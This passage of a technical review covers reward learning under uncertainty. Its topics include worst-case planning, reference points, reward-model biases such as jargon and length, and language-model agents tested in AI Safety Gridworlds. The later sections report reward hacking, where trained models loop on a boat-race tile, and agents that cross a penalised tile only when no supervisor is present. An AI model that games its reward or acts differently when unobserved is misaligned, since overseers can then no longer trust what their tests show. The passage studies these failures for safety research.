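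When all the features were present from the start, the method found the true reward after 10 to 30 answers, depending on how Liampas arranged the batches. The original method, which uses queries about a single environment, came close to optimal performance after about 50 answers but never found the reward exactly. In another experiment, each new batch contained unseen features, which had been zero in all the earlier batches. The agent reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. With ten answers per batch, the last two groups of features had not yet appeared, so this figure is hard to interpret as the number of answers needed to learn about all of them.

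Liampas also compared two kinds of caution. One takes the lowest of 10 or 100 sampled rewards in each state, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Subtracting the variance once gave the best combination of low regret and low variance. While the agent was still very uncertain about the new features, plans made this way had almost half the variance of plans based on the average. However, the experiment did not count entries into harmful cells, so the lower variance does not show that the agent behaved more safely.

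The variance penalty does not distinguish between good and bad uncertainty. If three candidate rewards give a cell 20, 25 and 30, the average is 25 and the variance about 17, so the cell scores about 8. The agent would prefer a certain 10, although every candidate gives the cell at least twice that. Liampas calls this "blindness to success" and found that cautious agents sometimes stayed near the start. A large enough multiplier could make an agent choose something known to be harmful over something good but uncertain.

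### Rewards need a reference point

The result of worst-case planning also depends on which outcomes each reward scores as zero. Suppose a programmer records glow as 0 for a glowing cell and −1 for an unlit one, keeps the three sets of weights, and counts features only in the cell where a run ends. The goal is now worth 10, 5 and 0 under the three rewards, and the lava is worth 0 under all of them. Under each reward, both cells lose the same amount, so the difference between them is unchanged and an agent that averages the rewards behaves as before. But the lowest reward is now 0 for both the goal and the lava, so the cautious agent walks to whichever is closer. It enters the lava from cells 6 to 9, twice as many starting cells as for the averaging agent.

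The change has made the lava the reference point. If one option is worth zero under every reward, a cautious agent chooses it unless another option is better under all of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore measure each reward relative to something fixed. They tried three references:

- The start state, which makes the agent tend to stay where it is when it is very uncertain.
- The average features of the training behaviour, which makes it try to reproduce that behaviour.
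- The logarithm of the normalising constant over all paths, which compares each path with the alternatives available under the same reward.

In the corridor, with either of the first two references, the goal scores 10 points more than the lava in the worst case, no matter how the programmer records glow. In Lavaland, the training behaviour was the best reference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps were enough like the training map to allow a similar path, and they expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation.

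Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use a reference policy. They consider every reward whose correlation with the given one is r in the situations that this policy visits. All these candidates have the same average and the same spread under the reference policy, so none can look bad merely because its zero is in a different place. If we rescale the given reward R̂ to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under that policy, the worst-case improvement from switching to a new policy π is

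$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat R]^2}$$

The quantity χ² measures how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from the reference policy's. Suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy raises the given reward by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.9 standard deviations. If χ² is 10, the true reward could fall by as much as 0.4 standard deviations, so the agent would do better to keep the reference policy.

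The candidate reward functions can assign arbitrarily low values to places that the reference policy never visits. An agent that strictly maximises worst-case return would therefore avoid the lava, but also every harmless new place. In five environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case returns than an earlier method that optimises the given reward with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. This measure favours their method, which maximises worst-case return.

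### The true reward has to be among the candidates

Planning for the worst case doesn't protect the agent if every candidate reward gives a dangerous state too high a value. The three rewards in the corridor all have a lava weight of 0, so even the cautious agent assigns no penalty to lava and avoids it only because it is a dead end. Adding the correct reward to the candidates lowers the worst-case value for lava to −10, and adding one with a lava weight of −100 lowers it to −100. The data don't determine how low the candidate weights should go, so the strength of the penalty depends on the range of rewards that the prior allows.

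Asking the designer a question can make things worse when the candidate rewards are wrong. Suppose the agent asks about the harmless cell worth +8, using a run that starts in cell 7. The designer wants the agent to go to that cell, and only the reward with a glow weight of 10 sends it there. If the agent then discards the other two candidates, it also assigns +10 to the lava and enters it from cells 6 to 9.

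Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a prior that includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. If the robot saw terrain only as red, green and blue values, probably no linear combination of the three would express the designer's preferences. *Active Inverse Reward Design* notes that the true reward need not be linear, as long as the agent can put a prior on the possibilities and approximate the posterior. A wider set of candidates is more likely to include the right one, but it also gives the agent more reasons to avoid anything new. The model of the designer could also be wrong, since it treats mistakes as random and real designers may repeat the same kind.

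The range of candidate rewards seems to explain much of the result in an experiment with mud, a terrain absent from the training demonstrations. In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated ground robot on demonstrations in which a person drove almost entirely on asphalt, with grass nearby. The robot could recognise asphalt, grass and mud, and its candidate rewards gave each a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1, for 64 combinations.

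The method gives a terrain the lowest weight if its uncertainty is at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average weight otherwise. The uncertainty for mud was 0.981 with a uniform prior and 0.797 with a prior that encoded a preference among the terrains. Neither reached the threshold, so the robot used the average both times. Ellis and colleagues attribute the low weight for mud to its high uncertainty. But the possible weights of −2, −1, 0 and 1 have an average of −0.5, and the weight with the uniform prior was −0.687. If the range had been symmetrical around zero, the average for mud might have been much closer to neutral.

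The test had three scenarios, each with a fixed start and goal. The baseline was standard inverse reinforcement learning, which left the mud at its initial weight of 0 and so preferred it to grass. These are averages over five runs:

| Method | Share of path in mud (scenarios 1, 2, 3) | Path length (scenarios 1, 2, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 31%, 17%, 90% | 327, 267, 465 |
| Uniform prior | 21%, 0%, 0% | 336, 436, 455 |
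| Informed prior | 6%, 0%, 0% | 343, 431, 493 |

Avoiding the mud lengthened the route by more than 60% in the second scenario but had little effect on its length in the first. The five runs all use the same learned weights and differ only because of imperfect mapping. They show that these weights keep the robot out of mud, but not how often the method would learn such weights from other demonstrations.

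With a slightly lower threshold of 0.95, the rule would have applied under the uniform prior and given both mud and grass a weight of −2. The robot would then have treated grass, which the demonstrator could see and chose to avoid, as no better than mud that nobody had mentioned.

### When the labels favour the hazard

The lava in Lavaland, the mud and Liampas's new features were all absent from the training data. A hazard that people have labelled as good is a different problem, because the candidate rewards may all give it the same value. If raters consistently give the corridor's lava +4, every reward that fits the labels does too, so the lowest value is also +4 and the cautious agent enters the lava from cell 9.

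*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* tests deliberately deceptive traps. Each trap gives the agent an observed reward of +4 but carries a penalty under the true reward. The goal gives +10 and each step costs 0.1. The method uses five estimates of each action's value and three simulated raters, and it scores actions by

$$\text{score}=\frac{\mu}{1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h}$$

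Here μ is the average of the value estimates, σ_m is the disagreement among them and σ_h is the disagreement among the raters. The general formula also multiplies each disagreement by adjustable constants, whose product is 1 at the paper's default settings.

On a 10 × 10 grid with three traps, a standard agent visited traps 4,289.5 times in the last 100 episodes of training, while an agent that used this score visited them 274.0 times, a reduction of 93.6%. Elsewhere the paper gives 141 and 10 visits for the same grid size and number of episodes, so the absolute counts are unclear, but the proportional reduction is similar.

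The way the raters were simulated helped the method substantially. One rater had a noise level of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so the raters disagreed most at the traps. People who were all fooled in the same way would not disagree. But the other source of uncertainty, disagreement among the value estimates, also reduced trap visits by itself. On a 6 × 6 grid, the standard agent made 16.2 trap visits. Discounting by the disagreement among the value estimates reduced this to 4, discounting by the raters' disagreement reduced it to 9, and using both brought it close to zero.

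A separate test, closer to ordinary mislabelling, added random noise to the ratings. With up to 30% noise, safety violations rose from 6.2 to 23.4 for the baselines but stayed below 1 for the discounting method. Such a method detects random errors more easily than consistent ones, because random errors produce disagreement.

It is unclear how often the cautious agent completed its task. Its true return on the 6 × 6 grid was −4.0, exactly what an agent would get for using all 40 steps without reaching the goal. However, the paper also reports an observed return of 9.1, which would fit an agent that did reach the goal. It gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, but the difference is 13.1. On the 10 × 10 grid, the average observed reward was 1.23, while a direct route to the goal that avoids the traps would earn about 8.2. The paper presents the low reward as a sign that the agent avoided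 the traps, but an agent that rarely reached the goal would also earn a low reward.

The formula shrinks uncertain values towards zero, so a trap with an estimated value of 4 still scores higher than bare floor. If the estimated value is negative, uncertainty raises the action's score. An uncertain action with a value of −6 and a denominator of 2 scores −3, which is higher than the −4 of a well-understood action.

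## Whether the gridworld findings hold for language models

Engineers train chat models on human preferences much as Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots, except that people compare two answers to a prompt instead of two clips. Researchers have found many spurious features in the resulting reward models. There is much less evidence about hazards, and the studies that put language models in gridworlds mostly reveal other faults.

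### Which features sway reward models

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each feature, a language model rewrote answers to 100 questions to exaggerate that feature. It then rewrote them again to produce a plain version, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

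Four reward models trained on the same public collection of comparisons disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The models strongly favoured lists, but people liked lists about as much and disagreement was only 12.6%, so this preference is not much of a fault by this measure.

The correlations in the training data were often weak. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, people chose the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one answer contained it. The reward models favoured jargon far more than the human judges did. This fits the earlier regression results, where an imperfect correlation was enough for a feature to receive weight, although jargon may also accompany other features that people liked.

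The direction of length bias varies between reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five models on school mathematics problems, each with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer of about 477 words. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes enough to prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Fein and colleagues link this penalty to training data curated to remove the preference for length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also reports that ordinary reward models penalise longer answers in mathematics.

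Expressions of doubt also had a large effect. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

### Three kinds of correction

Bharadwaj and colleagues made counterexamples from comparisons where neither answer had the unwanted feature. They used GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected answer and kept the original verdict. Further training on these pairs lowered average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreement with the user.

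Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the increases to overcorrection, because the original models' preference for these two features was no stronger than people's. In the new pairs, the feature appears only in the losing answer, so the model learns to penalise the feature instead of ignoring it. The corridor had a similar problem when a severe lava label gave glow a negative weight, which lowered the reward for a harmless lamp.

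In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model to ignore spurious features by labelling some pairs of answers as ties. They attach each of these pairs to an unrelated question, so neither answer is useful and the model learns to ignore differences in length and style. Other new pairs differ in a quality that matters, such as factual accuracy. The engineer never has to list the spurious features, but a language model has to identify the relevant ones. The paper reports that average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard set of test comparisons, rose by up to 5.4% (its introduction gives 4.5%). The feeding robot's faulty reward also passed this kind of check, but the method also picked better answers from batches of samples.

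Fein and colleagues remove a feature from the reward model's internal representation. They average the model's internal activations over answers with the feature and over answers without it. The difference, scaled to length 1, is a direction p. They then replace each activation vector h with

$$h' = h - (p\cdot h)\,p$$

so the final layer can no longer use that direction. This reduced the biases about length, expressed doubt and answer position without a significant loss of accuracy on a broader benchmark. It worked poorly for agreement with the user and for a preference for the style of particular language models, which a single direction does not capture well.

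### Removing one bias can strengthen another

A correction that works on test comparisons can still fail once a language model optimises the corrected reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a learned reward minus a penalty for each token (word fragment), with four seeds per setting.

| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
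|---|---|---|
| Mean answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Without the penalty, training did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the model switched from exploiting length to exploiting confidence. Brevity may also have harmed accuracy directly by leaving less room to work out an answer, although multiple-choice scores did not change.

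A simple calculation shows how the substitution can happen. Suppose length and confidence follow bell curves under the starting policy and the learned reward is a weighted sum of the two. Training with the usual penalty for departing from the starting policy shifts their averages by

$$\beta\,\Sigma\, w$$

where w lists the weights, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features under the starting policy and β is the strength of optimisation. Let β, both variances and both weights equal 1, and then remove the weight on length:

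| Correlation between length and confidence | Shift in confidence before | Shift in confidence after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 0 | +1 | +1 |
| +0.5 | +1.5 | +1 |

Hedging adds words, so confidence and length are plausibly negatively correlated. If they are, the correction doubles the shift towards confidence, even though the weight on confidence stays the same. If the correlation is positive, the same correction reduces the shift.

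The outcome therefore depends on the starting policy, which a fixed set of test comparisons may not represent. Lamparth and colleagues prove that with the same reward model, correction and test results, the outcome can be success, substitution or overcorrection, depending only on the starting policy. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward of every test answer. They reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases and found that none had enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. They propose training a policy on the corrected reward and measuring several features of its answers, which is a version of the retraining test.

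Pooling results over prompts can also hide a bias. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published length correction to five reward models, and the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the corrected models tended to reward shorter answers more, and three of these had a stronger length bias than before the correction. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* reports nearly constant average rewards across answer lengths for its corrected model, but those averages also combine different prompts, so they could hide a similar bias.

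### Prompts as start states

For language models, the prompt is the closest equivalent of a start state. Lamparth and colleagues model training as a one-step task in which the model receives a prompt drawn from a fixed distribution and gives a complete answer. Regret is then an average over prompts instead of over starting cells.

The comparison fails for distance, because the corridor's lava attracted the agent only from nearby cells, whereas a language model can give any answer to any prompt in one step. The closest equivalent to distance is how rarely the starting policy gives an answer, because training penalises departures from that policy. With β = 1, an answer that starts out a thousand times rarer than another needs a learned reward about 6.9 higher to become equally common. States do lead to one another in long conversations, but Bharadwaj and colleagues and Lamparth and colleagues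 studied single answers.

Some tests change the answers instead of the prompts. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs from real user votes in which people preferred the shorter answer. The rejected answer was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. These pairs break the usual correlation between length and preference, much as swapping the cubes' colours broke the one in the gridworld, but they do not show what happens on unfamiliar prompts.

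For a language model, a hazard would be an answer with a large penalty under the true reward, such as instructions that could injure the user. The experiments on biased features described here did not count such answers. A wrong trivia answer is more like a wasted step than like lava. Hazards may also be easier to cover in text than in robotics, because a rater can read and reject a dangerous answer without anyone acting on it.

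### Language models beside lava

In the AI Safety Gridworlds (Leike et al., 2017), the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures the behaviour the designer wants. The two differ in some tasks and agree in others, such as the lava task, where the agent has to go round lava to reach a goal and the layout changes between training and testing.

Çağatan and Zhao ran four language models 100 times on each of nine tasks in their text version of the suite. The prompts showed the map and the available moves but did not explain the goal or the rewards. On the lava task, where the best possible score is about 40, GPT-5-mini averaged −34.1 and Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged −6.5. The paper illustrates two runs, a success that scored 40 and a walk into lava that scored −55. If those scores are typical, GPT-5-mini succeeded in about 22% of runs and Qwen3-235B-Thinking in about half.

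The lava carries the correct penalty, so a wrong reward does not explain these failures. In the failed run, GPT-5-mini identified the lava, went below it and moved right. It then concluded that it was under the gap when it was still under a lava cell, and moved up. Giving the model its row and column numbers might prevent this mistake, but would not help an agent whose reward favoured lava. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may count columns better.

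Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the visible reward. The lava task was their clearest success at every size. Training worked less well on a task set on an island. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, and only one run of the largest model came close to the best score.

Before training, the largest model averaged −52.0 on the lava task and −2.1 on the island. Both scores are consistent with the model walking into the hazard in about two moves, if lava carries a penalty of about 50 and water carries none. Çağatan and Zhao suggest that the models mistake water for the goal because both end the episode, which would be goal misgeneralisation with the end of the episode as the misleading feature. But if water carries no penalty, an agent that has not found the goal scores higher by drowning quickly than by wandering,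 so the missing penalty may be enough to explain the result.

In the boat race task, the agent should complete laps of a track. It earns 3 for entering each of four arrow tiles in the right direction and loses 1 per move. The trained models instead stepped on and off one tile, which earned a visible reward of about 22 but a hidden score near zero. A lap takes eight moves and earns 12 − 8 = 4, and so does stepping on and off a tile four times. The visible reward therefore favours neither behaviour, just as the corridor's original labels did not determine the value of lava.

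The absent supervisor task comes closest to a start-state test. A tile on the short route carries a 30-point penalty, but the visible reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, which happens in half the episodes. After training, the visible reward exceeded the hidden score by about 15 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and for the better runs of the 7-billion-parameter one. An agent that always crosses the tile when unsupervised would produce this gap, which would not appear in tests run only with the supervisor present.

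A model can also score well for the wrong reason. For example, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored well on a task about accepting shutdown because it misidentified the shutdown tile as an object to collect.

### Learning rules from warnings

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) tests whether a language model can work out what is dangerous from yes-or-no warnings. The model plans three runs, receives the visible reward and a warning after each dangerous move, and then writes rules for the next three runs. Its weights do not change. The experiment covers five of the gridworlds, but not the lava task.

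In one task, pushing a box into a corner shortens the route but causes irreversible damage. The direct route has a visible reward of 45 and a hidden score of 35, while a detour earns 43 on both. With warnings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 learned to approach the box from the west and typically scored 43, but it usually kept to the direct route without them. A warning gives the agent the same kind of information as the lava label in the corridor, but only after the agent has made the dangerous move.

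An agent can behave unsafely without triggering a warning. In Gallego's version of the supervisor task, a warning appears only when the hidden reward is lower than the visible one, so stepping on the tile under supervision produces a penalty but no warning. Claude's median hidden score over three seeds was 25, with a median of zero warnings. A run that crosses the tile scores 17 and a safe run scores 41, so an average of 25 fits two crossings and one safe run.

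Gallego also claims that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. But the comparison agent always received the message "No safety warnings", even after dangerous moves, although it had been instructed to look for warnings. In the boat race, its hidden score fell from 20 to −10, but its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it was not successfully exploiting the visible reward.

False alarms did moderate harm on average. When half the safe moves produced a warning, the mean hidden score fell by 15%, though it fell by 59% in the supervisor task. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which would correspond to unlabelled lava, but expects them to do more harm.

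### What the designers chose

This evidence may mean that gridworlds isolate a mechanism that also operates in much larger systems. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred jargon, though nobody had put that preference there deliberately, and the length penalty, meant only to shorten answers, also raised confidence. Small maps also allow exact explanations, such as the short calculation behind the tie in the boat race.

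Gridworld designers choose the features, the map and the shift so that a particular failure can occur. Gallego's five office tasks, which replace cells with actions such as migrating a database, are built the same way. For example, closing a support ticket without resolving it earns 3 on the visible score and −1 on the hidden one. These tasks show that the result does not depend on a map, but they do not show how often real work contains such conflicts. Bharadwaj and colleagues likewise deliberately exaggerated features, so their disagreement rates do not measure how often reward models misjudge ordinary answers.

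A closer equivalent of the lava experiments would leave one kind of harmful answer out of a reward model's training data, train a language model on the resulting reward, and count its harmful answers to prompts that increasingly invite them. Comparing it with a second language model, trained on a reward fitted to the full data, would show how many of those answers were due to the missing data. None of these studies combines those steps.
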